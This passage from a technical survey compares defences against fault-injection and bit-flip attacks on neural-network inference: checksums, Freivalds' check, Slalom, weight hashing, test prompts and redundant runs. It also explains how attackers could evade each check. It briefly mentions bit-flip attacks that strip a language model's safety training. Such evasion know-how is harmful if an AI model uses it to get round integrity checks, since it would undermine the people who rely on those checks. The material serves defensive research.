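Hommes and colleagues changed one chosen byte with an electromagnetic pulse in 5.8 to 34.3% of attempts, which gives a rough idea of the odds. If the hits were independent, four would all succeed in 1.4% of attempts at the highest rate and in about 1 in 88,000 at the lowest. Two hits, which are enough to evade a check that uses only row sums, would both succeed in 11.8% and 0.3% of attempts, respectively. The group's voltage glitches hit more often, but most published hardware attacks have been less precise.

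A single fault can cause errors that cancel in a checksum. Ji and colleagues give the example of a memory fault that swaps two columns of C, which can happen when the address decoder fails. Both columns in their example add up to 12, so the swap passes the column check as well as the row check. The equal column sums are a coincidence, but swapping columns never changes a row sum. A program that checks only row sums, as it might when it relies on stored sums of the weights, would miss every swap of two output channels. A row sum weighted by column position would detect such a swap. Ji and colleagues worked out this example on paper and do not report a physical attack.

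Flips in stored weights are also easier to combine than transient faults, because they persist and the attacker can cause them one after another. Two flips of opposite sign in the same row of B leave that row's stored sum valid.

### Freivalds' check

A fixed checksum has blind spots because it always combines the same entries in the same way. In 1977, Rusins Freivalds published a check that combines them at random:

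1. Draw a vector w of n entries, each 0 or 1 with equal probability.
2. Multiply B by w, and then multiply A by the result to get A(Bw).
3. Multiply the computed product C by w.
4. Accept C if the two vectors are equal.

A correct product always passes in exact arithmetic. One round takes about 3n² multiplications, compared with n³ for the product. The ordinary row check is the special case in which every entry of w is 1.

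A wrong product passes with a probability of at most 1/2. To prove this, let D = C − AB be the error matrix. The check passes only if Dw = 0. Since C is wrong, D has at least one entry dᵢⱼ that is not zero. Entry i of Dw is

dᵢⱼwⱼ + R, where R is the sum of dᵢₖwₖ over all k other than j

Suppose the program draws wⱼ last, so that R is already fixed. The entry equals R if wⱼ is 0 and R + dᵢⱼ if wⱼ is 1. These two values differ, so at most one of them is zero. Since wⱼ is equally likely to be 0 or 1, the entry is zero with probability at most 1/2.

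In the example, Dw has the entries 8(w₁ − w₂) and −8(w₁ − w₂), so the check passes only when w₁ = w₂. With w = (1, 0), Bw = (5, 7) and A(Bw) = (19, 43), but the faulty product gives Cw = (27, 35), which exposes the error. With w = (1, 1), both sides are (41, 93) and the check misses the error. Two of the four vectors of zeros and ones detect the error, so 1/2 is the best possible bound for such vectors.

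The bound holds for every wrong product, however the attacker chose it. With k independent vectors, the probability of missing an error is at most 2^−k. Twenty vectors bring it below one in a million, and for n = 4,096 they add about 1.5% to the number of multiplications.

A larger range of random values achieves the same with fewer rounds. Suppose the program calculates modulo a prime p and draws each entry of w from 0 to p − 1. For any R, exactly one value of wⱼ then makes dᵢⱼwⱼ + R zero, so a wrong product passes with probability at most 1/p. In the example, w₁ and w₂ are equal with probability exactly 1/p.

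The modulus has to be prime. Ordinary 32-bit integers wrap around at 2^32, and flipping the top bit of an accumulator changes it by 2^31. In wrapped arithmetic, 2^31 times any even number is zero, so the check would miss this flip half the time even if the program drew w from all 32-bit integers. The prime must also be large enough that no possible error is a multiple of it, because the check cannot detect such an error.

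### Real numbers and rounding

For floating-point products, Ji and colleagues draw the entries of w from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. Entry i of Dw is then also normally distributed, with mean 0 and standard deviation

σᵢ = √(Σⱼ dᵢⱼ²)

If row i contains any error, σᵢ is positive, and the probability of getting exactly zero is zero. So in exact arithmetic, a single round would detect any wrong product with probability 1.

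Rounding weakens this guarantee because the program has to accept small differences. If it accepts differences up to ε, a wrong product passes with a probability of at most

2Φ(ε/σ) − 1

where σ is the largest of the σᵢ and Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. For errors much larger than ε, this is about 0.8 × ε/σ. In the example σ is 11.3, so with ε = 0.01 the error would pass about 0.07% of the time. If σ equals ε, the bound is 68%, and for much smaller errors it approaches 100%. Randomization stops an attacker from hiding large errors by making them cancel, but the error budget below the detection threshold remains.

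The Gaussian check can be worse than an ordinary sum at detecting a single error, because the random weight for that entry may be close to zero. A plain sum would catch an error ten times as large as ε, but one Gaussian round misses it about 8% of the time. Four rounds reduce this to 0.004%. Another solution is to draw each entry of w as +1 or −1. A single error then keeps its full size, and the argument behind Freivalds' bound still works, because the two possible values of entry i differ by 2dᵢⱼ, so at most one of them can lie within ε of zero if dᵢⱼ is larger than ε.

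### What the guarantee requires

The proof assumes that the error does not depend on w. An attacker who knows w can easily break this assumption. If w = (3, 5), adding 5 to a row's first entry and subtracting 3 from its second leaves the row's weighted sum unchanged, because 5 × 3 − 3 × 5 = 0.

An attacker can gradually learn a vector that the program reuses. With a fixed vector of zeros and ones, a pair of errors such as 8 and −8 in one row either always passes the check or never does, and the attacker learns which from one attempt. The program should therefore draw a new vector after every alarm. It also needs a fresh random seed at every start, because otherwise an attacker could restart the device and try again against the same vector.

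An attacker cannot fit the errors to w if w is drawn after the program has computed C. If an untrusted party computes C, that party must commit to C before learning w. Drawing w earlier is also safe if w stays secret.

The program must then use the same C that it checked. In *Trusted Hardware Acceleration for Malicious-Secure Function Secret Sharing*, Xue, Li and colleagues (2026) address this problem for a protected module beside a GPU. An attacker who controls the host could submit correct data for checking and then swap the buffer. To prevent this, the module freezes the submitted bytes before it creates any challenge and later uses those same bytes. They exclude physical attacks, but a fault that corrupts C between the check and the next layer would have the same effect as a swapped buffer. The next layer's check would miss it, and so would an ordinary checksum.

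Finally, the check must run correctly. A fault that sets w to zero makes both sides of the comparison zero, so every product passes. The program can reject a zero vector, but an attacker may also be able to make it skip the comparison.

### Slalom

*Slalom* (Tramèr and Boneh, 2018) is a complete system built around Freivalds' check. It runs on a server with an enclave, a part of the processor that isolates a program and its memory from all other software, including the operating system. Enclaves are slow, so Slalom computes the matrix products on a fast, untrusted GPU and checks the results inside the enclave.

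Before the first input arrives, the enclave draws a secret random vector s and computes s̃ = Ws for the weight matrix W of each layer. For each input, it then repeats the following steps for every layer:

1. It sends the layer's input x to the GPU, which returns y, supposedly equal to xW.
2. It compares y·s with x·s̃ and stops if they differ.
3. It adds the bias where needed, applies the activation function itself and uses the result as the next layer's input.

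With W = B from the running example and s = (3, 5), the stored vector is s̃ = (45, 61). For the input x = (1, 2), the correct output is y = (19, 22), and both sides of the check equal 167. If errors of 8 and −8 change y to (27, 14), the left side becomes 151 and the check fails, even though the plain sum of the outputs is still 41.

Each check takes one multiplication per input and one per output, far fewer than the layer itself requires. Like stored row sums, s̃ also reveals faults that later corrupt weights in the GPU's memory.

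Slalom converts weights and inputs to integers and calculates modulo 2^24 − 3, which lowers accuracy by less than half a percentage point. It draws the entries of the secret vector at random from about a million values and checks each layer twice, so a wrong result passes with a probability of about 1 in 2^40 per layer. For a network with 50 layers, Tramèr and Boneh put the chance that a wrong answer from the GPU is accepted at less than 1 in 22 billion. Reusing the secret vector increases this chance at most in proportion to the number of checks.

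Verified inference was 6 to 20 times faster than running the whole network inside the enclave. VGG16 gained the most, partly because its weights did not fit in the enclave's memory. Storing s̃ instead of the weights reduced the memory needed from 550 to 36 megabytes. But Tramèr and Boneh estimate that an unprotected GPU is at least 50 times faster than the enclave, so Slalom still runs at no more than about 40% of the unprotected speed.

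Slalom's guarantee covers any pattern of faults in the GPU, so it is much stronger than a fixed checksum's. The guarantee does not cover faults in the enclave, which Tramèr and Boneh assume is secure. An attacker with a probe over the processor could target the stored vectors, the comparison or the activation functions, none of which Slalom checks.

### Generating text one token at a time

Freivalds' check saves work only if the program multiplies two large matrices. When a language model generates text for a single user, each layer multiplies one row of activations x by a weight matrix W. To check xW = y with a new random vector s, the program must first compute Ws, which takes as many multiplications as computing xW again.

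Slalom avoids this by precomputing Ws, but each new secret requires another pass through all the weights. In *Maverick*, Merbaum, Raeisi and colleagues (2026) object that Slalom's reusable secret leaks information over repeated queries. The leak should be slow with Slalom's parameters, because a wrong result very rarely passes the check, and each failed attempt triggers an alarm, after which the secret can be replaced.

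Maverick lets a user with an ordinary computer check the output of a large model running on an untrusted server. The simpler method of recomputing a few randomly chosen outputs would usually miss a single error. A user who checked 31 of 4,096 outputs would fail to notice one wrong output 99.2% of the time.

Merbaum and colleagues solve this with an error-correcting code, which turns the m outputs of a layer into a longer list of N numbers. The code guarantees that even one wrong output changes at least a fraction δ of the list. Before deployment, anyone can apply the code to the weight matrix and publish the result. For each check, the user's computer picks t random positions in the list, gives them random weights and compares two weighted sums. It computes one from the encoded weights and the input, and the other from the encoded output. A wrong output passes with a probability of at most

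(1 − δ)^t + 1/(p − 1)

where p is the number of elements in the field. In one set of experiments, Merbaum and colleagues used δ = 1/2, t = 31 and a prime of about 2 billion, which gives about one in a billion per round, and ran two rounds. This assumes that the randomly generated code spreads errors as well as intended, which fails with a small probability.

The measured times show that the method needs large matrices to be worthwhile. These are for square matrices on a single processor thread, after preprocessing:

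| Matrix size | Multiplying (ms) | Verifying (ms) |
|---|---|---|
| 256×256 | 0.02 | 0.08 |
| 1,024×1,024 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 4,096×4,096 | 8.24 | 0.91 |
| 16,384×16,384 | 135.12 | 3.95 |

For the small layers typical of microcontrollers, running the product twice would be faster.

On Qwen3-32B, a 32-billion-parameter language model, a verification took 8.5 milliseconds on a laptop. The laptop received about 8 verified tokens per second. For short prompts, the network connection was the main limit, because the server had to send 13.8 megabytes of intermediate results per token. For comparison, Merbaum and colleagues cite FlashProve, an Anthropic system that produces a cryptographic proof of the model's computation. FlashProve needed 58.8 seconds on an H100 GPU to prove one token of Llama 4, a 400-billion-parameter model, and about 21 seconds to verify the proof. With Maverick, the laptop received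 7 to 15 tokens per second from the same model.

Maverick also shows that exact checks are practical for large language models. It converts weights to 8-bit integers and scales the inputs so that no sum can exceed the prime. On two Qwen models this changed perplexity by at most 0.04%.

In the main experiments, the user's computer prepared its secret vectors in advance and reused them for all requests, much as Slalom does. In a separate test, Merbaum and colleagues drew new vectors for Qwen3-32B. This took about 1.5 seconds with the encoded weights and more than 7 seconds when the computer read all 32 gigabytes of weights from disk, but the encoded weights take up 256 gigabytes.

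Merbaum and colleagues designed Maverick against dishonest servers and did not test it with injected faults. An operator who only needs to detect faults in their own hardware does not need the encoded weights. If the program already stores the row sums of its weights, the operator can replace them with sums weighted by a secret random vector, different on each device, and redraw the vector after every alarm. For an integer network, this adds about one multiplication per output to the existing check, and errors that cancel in the plain sum no longer reliably pass.

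## Checking stored weights while the model runs

A checksum on a matrix product can detect a corrupted weight only if the program saved the sums of the weights before the fault. In the running example, flipping one bit changes the entry 5 of B = [[5, 6], [7, 8]] to 13, and the program computes C = [[27, 22], [67, 50]]. The column check multiplies the column sums of A, 4 and 6, by the corrupted B and gets 94 and 72, which match the column sums of C, so it misses the fault. Multiplying A by the saved row sums of B, 11 and 15, gives 41 and 93. The rows of C add up to 49 and 117, and this mismatch reveals the fault.

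Designers should compute every reference value for the weights from a trusted copy before deployment, never from the memory that the check is meant to protect.

Saved row sums follow this rule, but they miss a wrong weight when its input is zero. In a floating-point network, they also miss any change below the detection threshold. Checking the stored bits directly avoids both problems, because the bits do not depend on the input and storing a number involves no rounding.

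### Two bits for each group of weights

*RADAR* (Li, Rakin and colleagues, 2021) protects 8-bit networks against the progressive bit-flip attack. This attack uses gradients to find the bit whose flip increases the network's error most, flips it and repeats the search. Li and colleagues ran it 100 times on each of two classifiers, with ten flips per run. All 1,000 flips in ResNet-20 and 913 of the 1,000 in ResNet-18 hit the top bit of a weight, so the researchers built a check for that bit.

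The program divides each layer's weights into groups, adds up each group to get a total M, and keeps two bits of it:

S_A = ⌊M/256⌋ mod 2, S_B = ⌊M/128⌋ mod 2

Flipping the top bit of a weight changes M by 128, which always changes S_B. For example, if M is 300, S_A is 1 and S_B is 0. A flip that turns a weight of 5 into −123 lowers M to 172, so S_A becomes 0 and S_B becomes 1. Two such flips in the same direction change M by 256, which changes S_A, but two in opposite directions cancel and leave M unchanged. To make cancellation hard to arrange, the program builds each group from weights that lie far apart and uses a secret key to choose which of their signs to reverse.

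During every inference, the program checks each group of weights against signatures in on-chip memory as the weights arrive from main memory. With 512 weights per group, it detected about 9.6 of 10 flips in ResNet-18. The signatures took 5.6 KB, and the check added 1.83% to the running time in a simulation. A standard cyclic redundancy check, which detects any one or two flips in a group at any bit position, took 36.4 KB and added 9.7%.

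After a mismatch, RADAR sets the whole group to zero. Most weights are close to zero, so this does less harm than leaving a huge wrong weight. Ten bit flips reduced ResNet-18's accuracy from 69.79% to 0.18%, and zeroing brought it back to 60.69%, or 66.33% with groups of 128. But an attacker could exploit this repair, because each detected flip erases hundreds of weights. Reloading the model from a protected copy is safer where the delay is acceptable.

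An attacker who knows the scheme might flip the second-highest bit instead of the top one. Each such flip changes M by 64, which should change the signature about half the time. Li and colleagues estimate that the attacker would need around 30 of these flips to do as much damage to ResNet-20 as ten top-bit flips. If each has an even chance of detection, all 30 would go unnoticed about once in a billion attempts. The program would therefore still detect the attack, but it would repair only about half of the damage. A third signature bit detects single flips at this position.

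### One hash for each layer

Raising an alarm takes only one mismatch, so a program can check much larger blocks if it does not need to locate the fault. Javaheripi and Koushanfar (2021), in *HASHTAG*, store one byte per layer. They compute it with the Pearson hash, which goes through the weights in a secret order and updates a running value h with each weight x:

h ← T[h XOR x]

T is a table that contains every number from 0 to 255 once, in random order. A smaller example uses the numbers 0 to 3 and T = (2, 0, 3, 1). Starting from h = 0, the weights 1 and 3 give T[1] = 0 and then T[3] = 1. If a fault changes the first weight to 2, the results are T[2] = 3 and then T[0] = 2, so the hash changes. A single wrong weight always changes the hash, because no two entries of T are equal and so the difference persists through every later step. If two weights are wrong, exactly one value of the second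 restores the original hash (0 in this example). For bytes, an attacker who cannot predict the hash has a 1 in 256 chance of choosing that value.

To save time, the program hashes only the layers that the attack is most likely to target. It estimates the sensitivity of a weight p as (p × ∂L/∂p)², where L is the network's error, and ranks each layer by its five most sensitive weights. Javaheripi and Koushanfar ran the progressive bit-flip attack 50 times on each of six classifiers. Hashing one to five layers was enough to detect every run, and it needed at most 1.3 KB of storage and 1.8 milliseconds per inference. If a hash does not match, the user reloads the model.

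Hashing only some of the layers leaves the rest open to undetected attack. Javaheripi and Koushanfar assume that the attacker knows which layers the program hashes, but their experiments use the ordinary attack, which doesn't use this knowledge. The program hashed two of ResNet-18's 21 layers. An attacker who restricts the search to the other 19 might need more flips but would never cause a mismatch. Hashing every layer closes this gap. The tables and hashes for all 21 layers would take only 5.4 KB, although the running time grows with the number of weights.

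### Decoys and longer codes

Liu, Yin and colleagues (2023), in *NeuroPots*, try to influence which weights the attacker targets. They choose a few neurons as decoys and amplify their activations. A weight's gradient is proportional to the activation it multiplies, so a gradient-based search is more likely to select the weights that read from these neurons. The program checks only those weights with a checksum and overwrites them with clean copies after a mismatch. According to the review in *DeepNcode* (Velčický, Breier and colleagues, 2024), this adds less than 10% to the running time and at most 1.3% to the memory.

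The decoys restored accuracy to 90% after attacks that targeted them. But *Crossfire* (2025), which describes a defence for graph neural networks, argues that NeuroPots cannot detect changes in other neurons and so cannot certify that a repaired model is back in its original state. An attacker who suspects decoys can exclude unusually active neurons from the search. *Hessian-aware Training for Enhancing DNNs Resilience to Parameter Corruptions* (2025) found that networks trained to be less sensitive to wrong weights need 60 to 80% fewer decoys for the same protection, but this training does not help against an attacker who avoids the decoys.

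DeepNcode protects every quantized weight by storing it as a longer codeword. In ordinary 4-bit storage, one flip turns 5 (0101) into −3 (1101). In Velčický and colleagues' illustrative 7-bit code, the same change takes seven flips. The program decodes each weight before using it, so the network keeps the same accuracy without retraining. The weights take up 50 to 125% more memory.

Velčický and colleagues tested three search-based attacks on ResNet-18, ResNet-20 and VGG-11. They do not report a detection rate, but they do report the number of flips an attack needs. On average, this number rose by a factor of 6.6 to 7.6 for 4-bit weights and 11.3 to 12.4 for 8-bit weights.

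This is a good defence against Rowhammer, where each flip takes the attacker effort. It helps less against an electromagnetic pulse, which flips many bits with no extra effort. If a pulse flips 7% of the bits in a memory block independently, it damages about 40% of the 7-bit codewords. If the codewords differ from one another in several bits, most of the damaged ones would not match any weight. A decoder that reports these mismatches would reveal the attack, but the program would then have to reload the model.

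### Running an input with a known answer

A program can test whether the weights still produce the right result instead of reading them. *Deterministic and Statistical Strategies to Protect ANNs against Fault Injection Attacks* (Köylü, Reinbrecht and colleagues, 2021) proposes storing a reference image and the 1,000 class probabilities that the intact network computes for it. The program runs the image again from time to time, and any difference in the probabilities means that something has changed. The reference takes about 4 KB, and testing after every inference doubles the running time.

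This test raised an alarm in 64 to 84% of runs with one random fault in the weights or biases, depending on the network, and in at least 99.9% of runs with ten faults. Köylü and colleagues also report that it detected practically every fault that made a label wrong. However, they appear to have used each test image as its own reference, which would guarantee near-perfect coverage because a fault that changes an image's label also changes its probabilities. In operation, the reference image differs from the image the network is classifying, and a fault could affect one but not the other.

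Tahmasivand, Zahran and colleagues (2025), in *LM-Fix*, apply the idea to language models. After the model has written a response, but before the user receives it, the program feeds the model a fixed test prompt. The model computes a single token, and the program compares the output of the last layer with a stored reference. A longer prompt exercises the weights more thoroughly but takes more time. The researchers flipped 500,000 random bits, one at a time, in each of ten models with 1 to 30 billion parameters:

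| Length of the test prompt | Single flips detected | Added running time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 token | 8 to 48% | 0.3 to 0.7% |
| 10 tokens | 66 to 97% | 0.5 to 0.9% |
| 200 tokens | 91 to 99.8% | 1.0 to 7.7% |
| 1,000 tokens | 97 to 99.9% | 3.5 to 29% |

The flips that LM-Fix did not detect were mostly in low-order bits and did not noticeably change the model's perplexity. LM-Fix also detected every instance of two published attacks that use 5 to 25 flips to remove a model's safety training. However, Tahmasivand and colleagues tried these attacks on only one model, a 3-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2.

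Neither attack tried to avoid the test. In *BitFlipScope*, Karamat, Saif and Chamon (2025) object that a single fixed prompt may leave some weights unused, which an adaptive attacker could exploit. For example, many language models store a separate vector for each possible input token, and a test prompt reads only the vectors of the tokens it contains. Keeping the prompt secret and rotating among several prompts would make such an attack harder.

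The comparison must also be exact to detect small changes. In a floating-point model, the program should therefore always run the test with the same code and batch size, because changing either may change the order of additions and cause false alarms.

### Counting active neurons

A second detector by Köylü and colleagues uses the real input instead of a test input. For each layer, it computes the share of neurons with an output above zero. It raises an alarm if this share differs too much from the layer's average on 1,000 clean images, for example by more than three standard deviations. This adds less than 2% to the running time.

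The reported coverage is above 96%, but this figure includes every undetected fault that did no harm. Since only 1.7% of single faults in AlexNet made its label wrong, a detector that never raised an alarm would score 98.3%. Their figures also allow a stricter calculation, which counts only harmful faults:

| Network | Random faults | Runs in which the faults made the label wrong | Share of these runs detected |
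|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 1 | 1.7% | 53% |
| AlexNet | 10 | 14.0% | 78% |
| VGG | 1 | 2.2% | 64% |
| VGG | 10 | 16.4% | 81% |
| GoogleNet | 1 | 3.0% | 90% |
| GoogleNet | 10 | 23.8% | 94% |

Each single-fault row is based on only 17 to 30 harmful runs, so its figures are rough. The detector also raised a false alarm on 1.6 to 3.8% of clean images. With a car camera that takes 30 pictures a second, that would mean a false alarm every second or two. Köylü and colleagues suggest running the reference image after each alarm and acting only if both tests find a fault. This removes the false alarms, but it would also miss any fault that disappears before the second test.

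### Finding and repairing the damage

Reloading a large language model can take a long time, especially on a device that has to download it, so LM-Fix tries to repair individual weights. It first clears the cache and repeats the test, in case only the cache was corrupted. If the mismatch remains, it compares each layer's output with a stored reference to find the faulty layer, then narrows the fault down to certain rows and columns of the weight matrix.

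LM-Fix can then calculate the original weights from saved products. Suppose the stored product of the test row (1, 2) and the correct matrix B is (19, 22). Once LM-Fix has located the error in the first entry of column 1, it solves 1 × b + 2 × 7 = 19 to get b = 5. With more test rows, it can recover more weights. It treats the bit patterns of the weights as integers, so rounding does not affect the result. It can restore up to 50 weights per layer and is over 100 times faster than reloading the model. The stored products take up 1.9 to 5% of the model's memory.

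BitFlipScope can look for the damaged part of a language model even without a clean copy. Each block of such a model adds its result F(h) to its input h. The program multiplies this contribution by a factor α:

output = h + α × F(h)

The program tries eight values of α between 0.6 and 1.4 for each block and adds up the changes in the model's prediction error. The total tends to be much larger for a damaged block than for the others, and the program can then weaken that block's contribution. A model with 32 blocks requires 256 measurements of the prediction error, so the method is suited to diagnosis after an alarm, not continuous checking. It would probably miss a fault that affects only rare inputs, because the average error would hardly change. If a clean copy exists, the program compares the activations of the two models to find the damaged block, then compares hashes for only a few of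 that block's weight matrices. Karamat and colleagues report consistent results across several model sizes.

### Biases and normalization parameters

RADAR and DeepNcode check the small integers that make up most of a quantized network, and HASHTAG hashes the weights of selected layers. None of the three checks the high-precision biases and normalization parameters that CoarseHammer targets. RADAR's signatures and DeepNcode's codewords would not detect a bit flip in a bias.

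Earlier researchers ignored these parameters because they seemed too small for Rowhammer to hit precisely. Abumandour and colleagues show that an attacker doesn't need that precision if flipping any bit in them is enough. They consider a memory module in which one bit in 100 million can flip and an attacker who has searched one gigabyte of it. The attacker has a 0.26% chance of flipping one specific bit, but at least a 94.8% chance of flipping some bit in the targeted parameters of each of their six convolutional networks.

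Protecting the biases and normalization parameters as well takes little memory. ResNet-18 has about 5,800 biases once its normalization steps are merged into the convolutions, or 23 KB at 32 bits each. Two spare copies would make the model about 0.4% larger and let the program correct a wrong bias by majority vote. The Pearson hash works on any sequence of bytes, so it can cover these parameters too. Tests with a known input already cover them, because every run uses them.

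All of these references are valid only while the weights stay fixed. Some operators keep training a deployed model on new data, and they would need new signatures after every update. If they computed the signatures from the updated weights in memory, any fault already in those weights would become part of the reference.

### The time between checks and the safety of the references

A persistent fault can affect every answer between the moment it occurs and the next check. If the program checks every five minutes and answers one request per second, a fault at a random moment can affect 150 answers on average. Checking the weights after generating each response and before delivering it, as LM-Fix can do, is the better default. Tahmasivand and colleagues argue that longer intervals are acceptable because Rowhammer is slow, citing an experiment on graphics memory that took about 30 hours per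 memory bank to produce a useful flip. But slow preparation does not limit the damage after the flip, and an electromagnetic pulse acts at once. RADAR checks the weights on their way to the processor, which leaves only a short interval between check and use, but it misses faults that occur in the cache during that interval.

The stored references need protection too. Velčický and colleagues point out that an attacker can defeat RADAR with one additional fault that changes the right one or two bits of the stored signature. RADAR and HASHTAG therefore assume that the attacker cannot alter on-chip memory, which is reasonable for Rowhammer but not for a laser or an electromagnetic probe. A random fault in a stored hash would usually only cause a false alarm, because hiding a change requires one particular value.

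Stored limits are easier to exploit. The detector that counts active neurons stores a threshold for how many layers must look abnormal before it raises an alarm. Köylü and colleagues note that raising this threshold above the number of layers disables the detector. Flipping any of its high-order bits would do that. A program can guard against this by also storing a copy with every bit inverted and comparing the two before each use. LM-Fix's repair data take up 1.9 to 5% of the model's size, or 270 to 700 MB for a 14 GB model, which is too large for on-chip memory. After a repair, the program should run the test prompt again in case the repair data were wrong. DeepNcode depends on an intact decoding routine, which Velčický and colleagues assume is safe in flash memory. Faults can also hit the checking code.

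No check of the stored weights can detect a transient fault in the arithmetic. If a pulse corrupts an accumulator while the network processes a user's input, the weights stay correct, and a test input run afterwards gives the expected result. Tahmasivand and colleagues state that LM-Fix also handles faults in arithmetic operations, but this can be true only of faults that recur during the test. Of these methods, only counting active neurons checks the run that produces the answer, and it missed nearly half of the harmful single faults in AlexNet.

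## Redundant inference, voting and randomized repetition

Running the inference a second time can expose a transient fault that changed the answer in only one of the runs. Repetition also covers operations that checksums cannot, such as ReLU and softmax. It at least doubles the computation, and it fails when both runs give the same wrong answer. This very rarely happens by chance, but an attacker can try to cause it.

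### Repetition in time and in space

Repetition in time runs the network twice in a row on a single processor, which doubles the delay but needs almost no extra memory. Repetition in space runs the network on two processors, or two parts of one chip, at the same time, which keeps the delay short but doubles the hardware. With either method, dual modular redundancy (DMR) compares two results and raises an alarm if they differ. Triple modular redundancy (TMR) takes the majority of three results, so it can continue after one wrong run, but it needs 200% more running time or hardware than a single run.

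Whether it is safer to run redundant copies simultaneously or in sequence depends on the fault. If two copies run in step on the same chip, one voltage glitch can hit the same instruction in both, while a laser or an electromagnetic pulse may hit only one. If the copies run in sequence, the attacker has to inject a fault into each run, unless the first fault persists into the second run.

The program can compare either the labels alone or all the output scores. Comparing scores bit for bit also exposes faults that change the scores but not the label, which gives early warning of attacks that have not yet changed a label. This requires a network that always produces the same scores for the same input. Doran and Reif (2020), in *Examining Redundancy in the Context of Safe Machine Learning*, confirmed that small networks for classifying handwritten digits meet this requirement by presenting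 the same image 10,000 times.

Two identical networks share every design flaw, so Doran and Reif also compared networks with different designs. Without any injected faults, the pairs disagreed on 0.30 to 1.58% of the test images. For a camera that takes 30 pictures a second, even the lowest rate would cause a false alarm about every 11 seconds. But the comparison also caught ordinary mistakes. The three convolutional networks each mislabeled 0.39 to 0.49% of the images, but any two of them agreed on a wrong label for only 0.21 to 0.25%.

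Adding the scores of two networks, instead of comparing their labels, raised accuracy slightly above that of either network alone. This would be a poor defence against faults, because one very large score from a damaged network would dominate the sum and the fault would go undetected.

### Two runs or three: an illustration

The numbers in this illustration are calculated, not measured on a duplicated network. Suppose an attacker strikes every run, and each strike independently causes the same wrong answer with probability p = 0.343 and otherwise leaves the answer correct. This is the highest rate at which Hommes and colleagues made one chosen change to one chosen byte with electromagnetic pulses.

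| What the program does | Probability of accepting the wrong answer | With p = 0.343 |
|---|---|---|
| Runs once | p | 34.3% |
| Runs twice and stops if the answers differ | p² | 11.8% |
| Runs three times and takes the majority | 3p²(1 − p) + p³ | 27.2% |
| Runs twice and repeats the pair until the answers agree | p² / (p² + (1 − p)²) | 21.4% |
| Runs three times and stops unless all agree | p³ | 4.0% |

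A majority vote over three runs is weaker than comparing two runs, because the attacker needs two hits either way and the vote gives three chances to get them. If the chance p of a hit on each run is above one half, the vote is worse than a single run. With p = 0.6, for example, the majority is wrong 64.8% of the time.

A program that compares two runs can also lose its advantage over voting if it settles disagreements with a third run, so withholding the answer is safer. In the illustration, the two answers differ 45.1% of the time. If a third run breaks the tie, the attacker wins 34.3% of these cases, which raises the attacker's overall success rate from 11.8% to 27.2%, the same as for voting.

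The attacker may also try again on the next input. If the device discards the answer after each mismatch and continues, the chance of at least one accepted wrong answer reaches 71% after ten inputs. If it locks at the first mismatch, the attacker's total chance is p/(2 − p), or 20.7%, however many inputs there are. Locking only at the third mismatch raises this to 50%. Attempts in which both strikes fail do not count towards the lock, because both answers are correct and so match.

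If a device locks on every mismatch, anyone who can cause a mismatch can shut it down. A face-recognition door lock can refuse to open, but a car cannot stop classifying the road ahead while it is moving, so its designers need a fallback, such as a second computer or a slow stop at the roadside.

When random faults are the only concern, the ranking reverses, and engineers have good reason to prefer voting. Suppose that a random fault causes a particular wrong answer with probability 10⁻⁹ per run. Two runs then agree on it with probability 10⁻¹⁸, and a majority of three accepts it with probability 3 × 10⁻¹⁸. At 1,000 inferences per second, this means one undetected error in about 32 million years with two runs and 11 million years with voting. Both rates are negligible. But two runs disagree about 63 times a year, and each time the device has to stop or recompute, while a majority vote continues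 with the right answer.

### Faults that the runs have in common

The illustration assumes that the strikes succeed or fail independently. But two runs of the same code execute the same instructions with the same timing, so an attacker who has found the right delay for the first run can reuse it for the second. The success rate may also vary from day to day with the temperature or the position of the probe. If it is 68.6% on half the days and zero on the others, the average is still 34.3%, but both strikes succeed 23.5% of the time instead of 11.8%. If the strikes always succeed or fail together, the second run adds no protection.

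The physical evidence suggests that double faults are feasible. On boards that signalled when to inject the fault, the voltage glitches of Hommes and colleagues produced the intended change in up to 100% of attempts. At that rate, needing a second fault would not stop an attacker. In cryptography, attackers can also aim the second fault at the check instead of the repeated calculation. Erata, Chiu and colleagues (2024) note in *Systematic Use of Random Self-Reducibility against Physical Attacks* that attackers can bypass Shamir's countermeasure, a well-known check on RSA signatures, and still obtain faulty outputs.

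A single fault can escape a comparison of two runs if both use the corrupted data. A second run would usually have repeated the lasting collapses that Kučerák and colleagues caused in a USB accelerator. The same applies to a corrupted bias, scale factor, lookup table or input. If a fault changes an image in memory before the first run, both runs classify the altered image and agree.

Keeping a separate copy of the weights for each run would force the attacker to make two matching changes, but would take twice the memory. Hashing the weights between the runs takes less memory and catches most of the same faults. The program can also compute a checksum of the input as it arrives from the sensor and verify it before each run.

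### Triplicating only the most important weights

Full triplication takes more resources than many devices have, so some designers protect only part of the network. To choose which part, they rank its neurons or weights. A simple method ranks neurons by their average output. Soroush, Shirazi and Raji (2025), in *Efficient Triple Modular Redundancy for Reliability Enhancement of DNNs Using Explainable AI*, criticize the 56% overhead of an earlier scheme that triplicates whole neurons. They instead rank individual weights using layer-wise relevance propagation, a method developed to explain a network's decisions.

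The method starts with the network's output and distributes its score backwards, layer by layer. Each neuron passes its relevance R to its inputs in proportion to their contributions:

relevance of input j = R × aⱼwⱼ / Σₖ aₖwₖ

Here aⱼ is the activation from input j, and wⱼ is its weight. If a neuron with a relevance of 1 receives activations of 2 and 1 through weights of 3 and 4, the contributions are 6 and 4, and the inputs receive relevances of 0.6 and 0.4. Soroush and colleagues adjust the rule for each type of layer, for example by assigning more relevance to positive weights in convolutional layers. They then sort the weights by relevance, store the top 1% in three copies and take a majority vote among the copies before using each weight.

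Keeping two extra copies of the most relevant 1% of weights increases weight storage by about 2%, and the program also needs a list of the protected weights. In simulations with AlexNet on handwritten digits, accuracy fell by no more than 2%. When the researchers selected the 1% by size instead of relevance, accuracy dropped below 30%.

These results provide little evidence about the other 99% of the weights, because the published procedure injects faults only into the selected ones. It also flips only bit 29 of each float32 weight, the second-highest exponent bit. This bit is already 1 in nearly every trained weight, so the flip shrinks a weight of 0.5 to about 3 × 10⁻²⁰. The test therefore measures the effect of setting important weights to almost zero. It doesn't cover the most destructive fault, in which a flip of bit 30 makes a weight grow to around 10³⁸.

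An attacker can also use a relevance ranking to find which weights are unprotected. Hong and colleagues found that about 42% of VGG16's weights cause serious damage when their top exponent bit is flipped. Protecting 1% of the network's weights therefore leaves at least 41% as targets.

Another approach is to protect certain bits in every weight. Yan, Shi and colleagues (2019), in *When Single Event Upset Meets Deep Neural Networks*, looked for the worst single flip in each group of layers of ResNet-56, a float32 image classifier:

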